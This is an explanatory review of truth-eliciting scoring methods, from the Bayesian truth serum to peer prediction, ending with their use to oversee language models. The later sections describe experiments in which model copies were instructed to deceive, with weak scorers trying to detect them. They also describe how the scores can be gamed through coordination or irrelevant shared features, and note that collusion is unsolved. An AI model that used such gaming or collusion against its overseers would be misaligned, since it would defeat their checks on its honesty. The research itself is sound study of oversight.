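The rule depends on a minority who know the answer and know that most people will get it wrong. Suppose the 35% who say no assume that everyone has heard of Harrisburg, so they predict that only 5% will say yes. The average prediction for yes falls to 60%. Since 65% say yes, "yes" is now the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule picks it.

The rule can't make up for bad evidence either. If a lying witness fools a jury, asking the jurors for predictions will help only if some of them have noticed the lie and expect the others to miss it. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence that respondents have. They suggest stating this limit in the question, for example by asking whether a rise in global temperature of more than 5% is more likely than not "given current evidence".

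The recent paper *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested these methods on four language models judging 871 code-review items. Every version of the truth serum it tried was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, as was the surprisingly popular rule. A smaller test on 150 questions from three standard benchmarks showed the same pattern. The theory assumes a large crowd, but with four voters, an answer's share of the vote can only be a multiple of 25%. The truth serum did improve calibration, meaning that the confidence attached to the answers came closer to how often they were right.

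*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also found that the surprisingly popular rule did no better than a majority vote among language models, and attributes this to capable models having fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects in people. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling models produced no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation needed for a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports similar findings and argues that models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

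Both explanations could be right, for different questions. The surprisingly popular rule can only improve on a vote when most respondents make a mistake and some others recognize it. It can't help when most of the models are already right, or when they have all learned the same mistake.

### Does the score make people more honest?

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum as an incentive by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list. A third of the items did not exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. Some participants also earned money for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. In the first experiment, the top third of participants by truth-serum score won $25 each. In the second, participants received money for each item according to its score.

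The table gives the share of nonexistent items that people claimed to recognise:

| | No incentive | Paid per item claimed | Truth serum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the effect of paying people to exaggerate. Without those payments, it barely changed how many real items they recognised. But it couldn't correct sincere mistakes. Even with the truth serum, 43% of people in the second experiment said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, an invented sequel to two real films.

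In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, again paying everyone for each item claimed. People who signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the nonexistent items, compared with 21% under the truth serum. Weaver and Prelec also held a vote on donating $4 per person to an arts agency. When the money was real, 44% voted in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% did, compared with 47% when their answers were scored with the truth serum. Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in a similar study in 2010. According to Lehmann's summary, 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one and 66% for a hypothetical one with the truth serum.

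Lehmann doubts that most of these experiments tested the score. The researchers usually told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. Prelec and his coauthors did the same in a 2012 survey of psychologists about questionable research practices, telling them that truthful answers would increase a donation to charity and that they did not need to understand how. If people take such a statement on trust, it should work equally well with any formula, or with none. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to convincing people that they are attached to a lie detector. He also points out that the promise may be false, since honest answers earn the most only if the assumptions hold and the other respondents are honest too.

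Later studies suggest that much of the effect comes from the statement that honesty will pay. In 2017 Frank and colleagues asked people to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid them more for heads and high numbers. The statement reduced exaggeration, while showing people their scores as they went along added little. In 2022 Baillon and colleagues found that the truth serum made no difference to what people said about their health, well-being and language skills, though it made them slightly less likely to accept an answer that the survey had already selected for them.

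The best evidence for the score itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people according to the truth serum without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. They claimed fewer nonexistent items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter significantly fewer than people paid a flat fee. They apparently learned that exaggerating reduced their pay. But Weaver and Prelec had set the payments in advance from an earlier experiment's scores, and did not ask these participants for predictions. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to payments that favour honesty, but it does not show that a group playing the full game would settle on honest answers.

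Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that the evidence on whether they make people more truthful is "limited and generally weak". He does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He finds that the intimidation method has a small but reliable effect. He thinks the complexity of most of the formulas is a large part of the problem, because researchers can hardly test responses to incentives that people don't understand.

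### Making it work for three people

In a small group, even people who fully understood the original formula might have a reason to lie. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three people, each of whom has had a good or a bad experience. All three believe that someone who has had a good experience should see a 76% chance that another person will report one.

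In a group this small, the formula compares Alice's answer with the others' reports one at a time. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, it adds one imaginary vote for each answer, so a single report of "good" counts as a frequency of two-thirds. But the person who made that report predicted that 76% would say "good", so Alice's answer looks less popular than predicted even when the other person agrees with her. If she has had a good experience, her expected total score is −0.45 for saying so and +0.30 for lying.

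Witkowski and Parkes solve this by using Alice's answer to adjust someone else's prediction. Suppose Bob has had a bad experience and predicts a 34% chance that another person will report a good one. If Alice reports "good", the mechanism raises his prediction by 34 points to 68%, and if she reports "bad", it lowers it by 34 points to zero. In general, it moves a prediction *y* up or down by the smaller of *y* and 1 − *y*. It then scores the adjusted prediction *y′* against Carol's report, and Alice receives 2*y′* − *y′*² if Carol says "good" and 1 − *y′*² if she says "bad". Alice expects to earn most when the adjusted prediction is closest to her own belief about Carol's report. A good experience makes her more optimistic than Bob's prediction alone would, so she wants the prediction to go up. On average she earns 0.79 for an honest report and 0.66 for a lie. She also receives a score for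 her own prediction, calculated in the same way.

This version works for any group of three or more people with a common prior, and nobody can score below zero. In the original, someone who predicts exactly 0% or 100% and is wrong can lose an unlimited amount. Witkowski and Parkes's proof covers only questions with two possible answers. Radanovic and Faltings extended the approach to questions with more answers in 2013, but respondents still have to make predictions, and each must estimate more percentages as the number of possible answers grows.

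## Peer prediction: paying informants for matching each other

The Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and a prediction. A judge who knows how one person's experience relates to another's can work out the predictions and ask only for the answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed this method for product reviews, referee reports and similar evaluations, and called it *peer prediction*. An honest review takes effort that mostly benefits other people, and reviewers may not report a bad experience because they want to be nice or fear retaliation.

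In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one satisfies 85% of customers and a poor one 45%, so a customer has a 65% chance of being satisfied. Alice is dissatisfied, so by Bayes' rule the chance that another customer, Bob, was satisfied falls to 54%. If she had been satisfied, it would have risen to 71%.

Paying Alice when her report matches Bob's would give her a reason to hide her bad experience, because she still thinks that Bob was probably satisfied. Miller and colleagues instead use her report to forecast Bob's. If she reports dissatisfaction, the judge forecasts a 54% chance that Bob will report satisfaction, and if she reports satisfaction, he forecasts 71%. He then pays her according to how well the forecast fits Bob's actual report.

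For this to work, the payment must follow a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating exactly what they believe. Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test, such as paying forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that formula, someone who thinks the chance of an event is 54% expects to earn 0.54*q* + 0.46(1 − *q*) by forecasting *q*. This rises with *q*, so she would forecast 100%. If the judge instead pays the logarithm of the probability, she expects 0.54 log *q* + 0.46 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.54.

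With natural logarithms, Alice expects to score −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.76 if she claims to have been satisfied. The judge can add a fixed sum to keep the payments positive. Alice doesn't need to do this calculation herself, but she must trust the judge's probabilities and expect Bob to be honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, as it is under the truth serum. The proof holds for any number of possible answers, provided that different experiences lead to different forecasts.

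The judge can also multiply the scores to reward effort. Someone who never tried the product does best by reporting satisfaction, which scores −0.656 on average. Someone who tries it and reports honestly averages −0.632. If trying the product takes a dollar's worth of effort, the judge must multiply the scores by more than 41 to make trying it worthwhile. Alice's pay for reporting satisfaction then varies by about $37 depending on what Bob says. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier always exists, but they assume that people don't mind this risk or that the judge can correct for their aversion to it.

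### When everyone says yes

Suppose all customers report satisfaction, whatever their experience. Alice knows what Bob will say, so she scores −0.34 if she reports satisfaction too and −0.62 if she doesn't. Nobody gains by changing their report alone, so this is an *uninformative equilibrium*. It also gives a higher score than honesty, which averages −0.63. Everyone reporting dissatisfaction is also an equilibrium, but it gives a lower score, −0.77.

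Miller and colleagues suggest deducting each person's payment from someone else's, so that the payments sum to zero and the group as a whole can't profit from collusion. But then honest customers don't profit as a group either, and they put in effort that colluders don't.

No payment rule based only on reports can eliminate uninformative equilibria. If nobody else's report depends on what they saw, Alice has no reason to let hers depend on what she saw. A judge can only make these equilibria less attractive. But Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that with two informants and one yes/no question, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty. In 2009 they showed that a judge with at least four informants can do better by paying an informant the most when her report matches a majority of the others, but not all of them.

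*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to modify the payments for yes/no questions so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. The judge must know the probabilities in advance, and one answer must be more common than the other. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a group that reversed all its answers could look just like an honest one.

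### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Judges rarely know the probabilities that these methods require. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) says they can instead ask informants for predictions, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or give them several similar tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh developed a method that uses several tasks in 2013, for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues simplified the proof and extended the method to questions with more than two answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016).

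Suppose Alice and Bob each say whether three texts, A, B and C, are well written. The judge picks A as the bonus text without telling them. Each of them gains one point if they agree about A, and loses one if Alice's answer on B matches Bob's answer on C. Since B and C are different texts, those two answers would match only by chance. The average payment is therefore the rate of agreement on the same text minus the rate of agreement across different texts.

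If half of all texts are well written and both raters are right 80% of the time, the payments are as follows:

| What they report | Agreement on the same text | Agreement across different texts | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Alice is honest, Bob always says yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both reverse their answers | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
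| Alice is honest, Bob reverses his answers | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both report whether the text is long | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Saying yes to everything no longer earns anything, because both rates of agreement rise to 100% and the difference between them is zero. Honest work earns a payment, and more accurate work earns more. If Alice improves her accuracy to 90% while Bob stays at 80%, the payment rises to 0.24. Reversing every answer earns as much as honesty, but Alice and Bob would have to coordinate and would still have to read the texts. Shnayder and colleagues therefore don't expect it to be a problem in practice. The last row assumes that half the texts are long, that length is unrelated to quality, and that both raters always judge length correctly. This case is the basis of the main objection to the method.

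With three or more possible answers, raters may be able to earn more by blurring distinctions. Suppose two graders mark essays as low, middle or high, and their honest marks for 100 essays are:

| | Bob: low | Bob: middle | Bob: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: low | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Alice: middle | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Alice: high | 1 | 4 | 30 |

When the two raters answer honestly, they agree on 62% of essays and would agree across different essays 33.5% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.285. If both call every middle essay low, they agree on 90% of essays and across different essays 54.5% of the time, and earn 0.355. The simple method rules out such gains only when one rater's honest answer makes every different answer less likely from the other rater. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 104 questions from 17 online courses, where students had made 325,523 assessments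 of each other's work. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible marks and for none of those with more.

Their solution, *correlated agreement*, counts two marks as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For every pair of marks *i* and *j*, the judge considers

Δᵢⱼ = P(Alice sees *i*, Bob sees *j*) − P(Alice sees *i*) P(Bob sees *j*),

and treats the pair as a match when Δᵢⱼ is positive. In the example, low and middle now match each other, so honest graders earn 0.355 and gain nothing by merging the two marks. The general proof is short. Honest graders earn the sum of all the positive entries of Δ. Any other strategy earns the sum of some selection of its entries, which cannot be larger. A grader who gives every essay the same mark earns zero, because each row and each column of Δ sums to zero.

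Merging low and middle earns the same as reporting them honestly, because the two marks match the same set of marks and the judge effectively treats them as one. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition under which honesty is strictly the best response to other informants' honesty: no two marks may have the same set of matches. Only about half of the course questions met this condition.

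The judge only needs to know which entries of Δ are positive, and he can estimate this from the reports. To stop graders from influencing their own scores, he uses the reports on half of the tasks to decide what counts as a match on the other half. The number of tasks he needs may grow with the cube of the number of possible marks.

### Agreeing about something irrelevant

Two raters who report each text's length instead of its quality earn 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest raters, without reading the texts. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help. Length varies from text to text just as quality does, so these raters still agree far more than chance would predict, which is what the judge meant to reward.

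Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raise this objection in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their examples are students who grade essays by counting grammatical errors and restaurant critics who review the decor without eating. They also prove that no method can avoid the problem if it relies only on reports and assumes no knowledge of how informants' signals are related. If quality and some irrelevant feature vary from essay to essay in exactly the same statistical pattern, reports of either earn the same on average. If judging quality also takes effort and seeing the feature takes none, all the graders are better off reporting the feature.

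Miller and colleagues had noticed a related difficulty. An economist on a mixed review panel may have some idea of how computer scientists will see a proposal. If the judge scores her against one of them, she has a reason to move her reported opinion towards theirs. Miller and colleagues recommend asking separately about everything that raters might notice, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service. A judge who can measure the irrelevant feature, such as a text's length, can also estimate chance agreement only from texts of similar length. Two raters who report length will then agree across different texts as well, and earn nothing. But he would have to think of every feature they might use.

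Occasional checks are a more general remedy. Suppose a check reveals an essay's true quality, and the judge pays graders for matching it, again subtracting chance agreement. An honest grader who is right 80% of the time earns an average of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 per checked essay, and one who grades by length earns an average of zero. Suppose also that reading an essay takes effort that a grader values at 0.03.

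If the judge checks a share *q* of the essays and pays a flat fee for the rest, reading honestly is worthwhile when 0.30*q* is more than 0.03. He therefore has to check just over 10% of essays, and honesty is then each grader's best choice whatever the others do. Now suppose that he replaces the flat fee with payments for agreement. On unchecked essays, graders who all report length earn 0.50 and honest graders earn 0.18. Honesty pays the group better only if

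0.30*q* + 0.18(1 − *q*) − 0.03 > 0.50(1 − *q*),

which requires checks on more than 56% of essays. A single honest grader among others who all report length would need a rate above 66%. The payments for agreement have made the judge's task harder, because his checks must now outweigh the reward for agreeing about length.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this result for every method of this kind they knew of. They assume that rewards are something like grades or points, which the judge can give out freely, and that he decides which essays to check without looking at the reports. They suggest that a judge who checked suspicious patterns more often might do better. Two of the three researchers had already used a system with spot checks alone in a large class, and report that it worked well over three years.

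De Alfaro and colleagues showed in 2015 that checks and peer comparison can work well together. They arrange graders in a tree. Staff check the graders at the top, and the judge scores everyone else against graders in the layer above. In the example, a student compared with an honest grader earns 0.18 for honesty and nothing for reporting length. This gives her a reason to be honest, which in turn gives the student below her the same reason. A few checks at the top can therefore support honesty throughout the tree. The result about spot checks doesn't apply to this scheme because it doesn't treat all graders alike, and every student has to know which layer she is in.

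Shnayder and colleagues accept that the objection identifies a limitation of their model. In practice, a judge who can never check the evidence has to trust that informants won't settle on the same feature without discussing it.

### Experiments with human raters

People can coordinate quite easily in a simple game. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited online workers to play children collecting sweets at Halloween. Each group visited one of two equally likely types of house, where either 20% or 70% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid players by comparing their reports. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other but saw a summary of the reports from earlier rounds, and each received their average payment per round as a bonus.

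The researchers tried four payment rules, each on just over 100 groups. The first two compared each player with one other member of a group of three. The other two compared each player with all the others in a group of four, following Jurca and Faltings's idea of paying less for unanimity.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all name the same sweet | Groups that settled on uninformative reports | Groups that settled on honesty |
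|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Matching on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | 11% on random reports, under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | none |
| Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

Under the first two rules, many groups found an equilibrium that paid better than honesty. When both sweets paid the same, players favoured gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some said afterwards that this was why. The other two rules mostly prevented such coordination but didn't make players honest. Even when honesty paid more than three times as much as unanimity, only 16% of players told the truth throughout.

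For comparison, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them reported honestly in every round. Payments designed to encourage honesty seem to have made people less honest. The comparison isn't perfect, because people on the flat fee saw no reports from other players and so couldn't coordinate with them.

Kong and colleagues also point out that reporting the sweet honestly took almost no effort, and that the researchers explained the payments without telling players that honesty was an equilibrium. Someone running a real survey would probably recommend honesty. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honest answers take much more effort. People are less likely to do such tasks properly for a flat fee, but they also save more effort by coordinating on an answer that requires no work.

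The number of possible answers may matter too. In another experiment from 2014, Faltings and colleagues found no sign that workers were coordinating on uninformative reports. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes suggest that this was because the workers had many possible reports to choose from.

Neither the *Trick or Treat* rules nor Miller and colleagues' original method subtracts chance agreement. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes compared methods that subtract it with methods that don't in simulations of peer grading. They used real assessments from several large online courses to estimate how different students' marks for the same work are related. Their simulated graders could be honest, always give the same mark, merge neighbouring marks, or mark too high or too low. Over time, more graders adopted the strategies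 that were earning more than average.

Under the older methods, graders tended to drift towards giving everyone the same mark. With simple payments for matching, this could happen even if most graders started out honest. In two-answer examples, subtracting chance agreement removed the incentive to always give the same answer, and honest reporting took over whatever mix of strategies the graders started with. Of the methods compared, correlated agreement made honesty most stable. But the simulated graders had no irrelevant feature, such as length, to report. The simulations therefore support using the multi-task methods against graders who always say yes, but not against graders who match each other by judging length.

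In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) asked farmers in India to report on their neighbours and told them that the reports would help determine who received cash prizes, which gave them a strong reason to lie. Without payments for accuracy, farmers lied in favour of their family and friends. Payments made the reports more accurate, and payments based on other farmers' reports worked about as well as payments based on checking the facts later. One peer-based rule was Witkowski and Parkes's small-group version of the truth serum, and Roth and Rigol found evidence that honesty maximised farmers' expected earnings under it.

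If the farmers had coordinated on some other answer, the peer-based payments should have done worse than the checks. Their conflicting loyalties may have helped prevent this, because farmers who each want to favour their own relatives will tend to tell different lies. Informants who all want the judge to believe the same thing could tell matching lies.

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) addresses the complaint that people don't understand the formulas. In its method, someone who answers yes earns the share of people who say yes minus the share that everyone expected beforehand. Someone who answers no earns the opposite. If the expected share is 44% and 60% say yes, each person who said yes earns 16 pence and each person who said no loses the same amount. People whose own experience is a yes should expect more than 44% to say yes, so an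 honest answer looks like a good bet. People can still profit by coordinating, because the rule cancels all bets only if everyone gives the same answer. If 95% said yes in this example, they would earn 51 pence each.

In the first experiment, 210 people had to say which of two boxes of coloured balls a virtual coin flip had selected. Before answering, they could see one ball from the selected box, but only if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised the share of tasks on which people did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points. Payments for correct answers raised it by 23 points, so peer betting achieved around two-thirds of that effect without using the correct answers.

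In the other experiment, in the autumn of 2020, Baillon and colleagues asked 692 students in the UK about situations that went against Covid-19 guidance, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. In the first week of betting, the share who admitted to being in such a situation at least once in the past week was about 10 percentage points higher with peer betting than with a flat fee. In the second week, it was 8 or 9 points higher. Showing people the earlier figures without offering a bet made no significant difference. Baillon and colleagues saw no comparable effect when they asked about "at least twice" instead.

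Nobody knows what the students had done, so more admissions do not necessarily mean more honesty. The first week's starting figures came from a survey that paid a flat fee, so a student who expected betting to bring out more admissions could have profited by admitting to something she hadn't done. The second week's starting figures came from the previous week's bettors, which should have removed most of this advantage, and the effect was nearly as large.

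## Peer prediction used to score language models

Miller and colleagues' method needs a forecast of one informant's report given another's. Their judge could calculate this forecast because customers had only two possible reports and he knew the probabilities, but he couldn't do this for a page of mathematical reasoning. A language model can supply the forecast because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Qiu and colleagues use such forecasts to score other language models' answers.

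Suppose Alice and Bob are models that have answered the same question separately. A third model, the scorer, reads the question and estimates how likely Bob's exact answer is. It then makes the estimate again after reading Alice's answer. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

The score is positive if Alice's answer made Bob's easier to predict and negative if it made his harder. The answering models, called participants, take turns as Alice and Bob, and each participant's total is the sum of its scores as Alice. The scorer is a separate model that only makes the predictions. Its prompt describes Alice and Bob as students and includes both students' answers to three earlier questions, which give the scorer some evidence of how each tends to answer. Most answers are 300 to 1,000 words long and include the reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score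 far more than the final answer does.

### Why the score measures shared information

Take the familiar case of a balanced yes/no question and two independent informants who are each right 80% of the time, and so agree on 68% of questions. An ideal scorer gives Bob's answer a probability of 50% before reading Alice's. Afterwards it gives 68% to the answer that matches hers and 32% to the other. With natural logarithms, Alice scores log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 when they agree and log(0.32/0.5) = −0.45 when they don't. Her average is

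0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45 ≈ 0.07.

For any pair of possible answers *a* and *b*, P(b | a)/P(b) equals P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)). The average score is therefore

Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which is the definition of the *mutual information* between the two answers. It is zero when the answers are unrelated, and natural logarithms give it in units called nats. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, proved this link and used it to explain both Miller and colleagues' method and the Bayesian truth serum.

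Mutual information is useful here because of the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that nothing Alice does to her own answer can increase the information it carries about Bob's. If she reverses a quarter of her answers at random, she agrees with Bob on 59% of questions, and her average score falls to 0.02 even if the scorer knows what she is doing. If the scorer assumes her answers are honest, her average is just below zero. Reversing every answer doesn't lower her score if the scorer knows about it, because the scorer can reverse them back. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that without advance knowledge of how informants' signals are related, a scorer can't always give honesty a higher score than this kind of relabelling.

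The inequality doesn't apply if Alice and Bob ignore their own answers and both report the same coin flip, because the coin is new information that they share.

| What they report | How often they agree | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| Alice reverses a quarter of her answers | 59% | 0.02 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 0 |
| Both report the same coin flip | 100% | 0.69 |

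Reporting the coin scores ten times as much as reporting honestly, for the same reason that reporting text length scored more than reporting quality under the earlier methods. Honest informants score so little partly because Bob's answer is only a rough guide to the truth. By a formula in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026), Alice's honest answer carries 0.19 nats of information about the truth, nearly three times as much as it carries about Bob's answer.

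Mutual information is also symmetric, so an ideal scorer would give Alice and Bob the same average score even if one of them were much more accurate. Ranking them requires a third participant. If Alice, Bob and Carol are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their average scores per comparison are 0.09, 0.07 and 0.04, which ranks them correctly. But if Carol copies Bob, Bob and Carol average 0.41 each and Alice only 0.12.

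### What the two theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem shows that honest answers are an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. It assumes that the participants and the scorer share the same prior beliefs about what answers to expect, and that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer. The second assumption rules out using the shared coin, so the theorem doesn't show that honesty scores higher than using the coin.

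The second theorem allows different priors. It assumes that participants and scorers draw their priors independently from one population of possible beliefs, and that these beliefs differ only by a limited amount. With enough participants and scorers, it is very likely that nobody can gain more than a small amount by being the only one to lie, because a lie that exploits one scorer's peculiar beliefs will not work on a large and varied group. The more the priors differ, the larger the group has to be.

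These assumptions fit the experiments poorly. In the main training test, a single scorer assessed models about sixty times its size, and it is unlikely to have shared their expectations about how to solve a physics problem. The theorems also assume that models try to maximise the score, but most of the models tested had never been trained on it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory alone gives no reason to expect the method to work on such models. The experiments are therefore better read as separate evidence about the method than as a test of the theorems.

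Qiu and colleagues point out another limitation in their talk at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. If Alice knows something that nobody else knows, reporting it doesn't help anyone predict Bob's answer, so she has no reason to mention it. Similarly, the only model to notice a flaw in a proof would gain nothing by pointing it out. Adding more varied participants makes it less likely that only one notices the flaw.

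### Training and testing with a weak scorer

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law, and used the known answers only to check their results. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers.

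The experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and a scorer with only 135 million parameters. Each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question. Training the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in 120,000 such pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on grades that a model assigned directly to each answer recovered less, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four copies were honest, so an answer that resembled the others was usually honest.

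Another set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. All the participants in a test were copies of one model, and some were told to give false but extremely convincing answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the scorers had between 135 million and 7 billion. The scores predicted honesty better when the participants were much larger than the scorer, and still worked well when they were over 100 times larger. Direct grading became less reliable as the gap grew, and was worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the grader's size. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

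They explain this surprising result by comparing the scorer to a juror who has to predict a defendant's answer with help from an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out the likely answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A much weaker juror has to rely on the testimony, so an honest informant greatly improves the prediction and a deceptive one greatly worsens it. This puts the two informants' scores further apart.

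The size gap between the scorer and the models it scores doesn't explain all the results. In a test with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, a 360-million-parameter scorer gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions when the copies had 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter scorer did so on 81% of questions when the copies had 1.5 billion parameters, but a 3-billion-parameter scorer did so on only 44% when the copies had 7 billion.

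### Where the score fails to track correctness

An honest answer can be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict correctness. The participants in this test had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of the scorer or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
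| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute these low figures partly to comparing a continuous score with a simple right or wrong. That may explain why they are small, but not why two of the peer prediction figures are negative. The juror comparison doesn't explain the negative values either. It suggests that a capable scorer should learn little from the informant, which would bring the correlation close to zero but not below it.

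On these questions, someone with a 7-billion-parameter model would do better to ask it to grade the answers than to use peer prediction. Peer prediction is more useful when no available model is capable enough to grade them. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the scorer by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This is sensible, but the judge must still be able to verify some answers, and the scorer that works best on those questions may not work best on the ones he can't check.

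The results also differ between subjects. The correlation between average score and average accuracy is 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' prior beliefs may differ less in scientific subjects. Shared misconceptions could also contribute, because if most models believe the same falsehood, an answer that repeats it will help predict the other models' answers better than a correct answer will.

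### When half the participants deceive

Since most of the participants in the training test were honest, the method might simply reward answers that resemble the majority's. Qiu and colleagues tested this by giving deceptive instructions to one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the test with two different scorers:

| Deceptive participants | Scorer with 7 billion parameters | Scorer with 360 million parameters |
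|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Honest answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| 2 of 4 | Deceptive answers score higher | Honest answers score higher |
| 3 of 4 | Deceptive answers score higher | No consistent result |

With the larger scorer, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With the smaller scorer, honest participants still scored higher in an evenly divided group, so its scores can't have depended only on similarity to the majority.

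In a group of two honest and two deceptive participants, each has one partner of its own kind and two opponents. Because mutual information is symmetric, an ideal scorer would give an honest participant as much for helping to predict a deceptive one as it would give the deceptive one for helping to predict the honest one. Which kind scored higher would then depend on whether two honest answers predict each other better than two lies do, and the scoring rule does not guarantee this.

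Qiu and colleagues also measured how a participant's score would change if only that participant switched between honesty and deception, which shows whether it has an incentive to switch. With the smaller scorer, honesty led to a higher score overall in all three groups, including the one with three deceptive participants. A deceptive model in that group could therefore have raised its score by becoming honest, even though the scores didn't reliably identify which answers were honest.

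The deceptive copies had the same instructions, but each answered alone, so they could not plan a lie together. They were also not told to exploit the scoring rule. The test therefore covers deception by many participants, but not collusion among them. Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs further research. In their talk, they suggest using large and varied groups to make collusion harder, but they describe their remedies for collusion and for knowledge that only one participant has as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

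### Other methods that need no answer key

*Peer elicitation games*, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, don't need a scorer. One model writes answers and three others judge whether each answer is correct. For each pair of these three, the method counts how often both say yes, both say no, or one says yes and the other no. It then calculates

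P(yes, yes) × P(no, no) − P(yes, no) × P(no, yes).

For two honest models that are each right 80% of the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, the determinant of the table of their joint answer frequencies is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both always say yes, it is zero. The method calculates this determinant on two separate sets of questions and multiplies the results, so the expected reward is never negative. Each model then adjusts its judgements over ten rounds to increase its reward, without any retraining.

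On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the three models' majority vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the best alternative that Chen and colleagues tried. The least accurate model improved from 42% to 69%, and all three finished within a percentage point of one another.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy whatever the other models do, but they assume that the models' judgements are independent given the truth. They justify this by saying that the models process their inputs separately. This prevents the models from communicating, but they can still have learned the same mistakes. Two of the three judging models come from the Qwen family, and one of those two also writes the answers. The reward also has the same weakness as mutual information. Under the formula above, two models that report the same coin flip get 0.25, while two that report honestly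 get 0.09.

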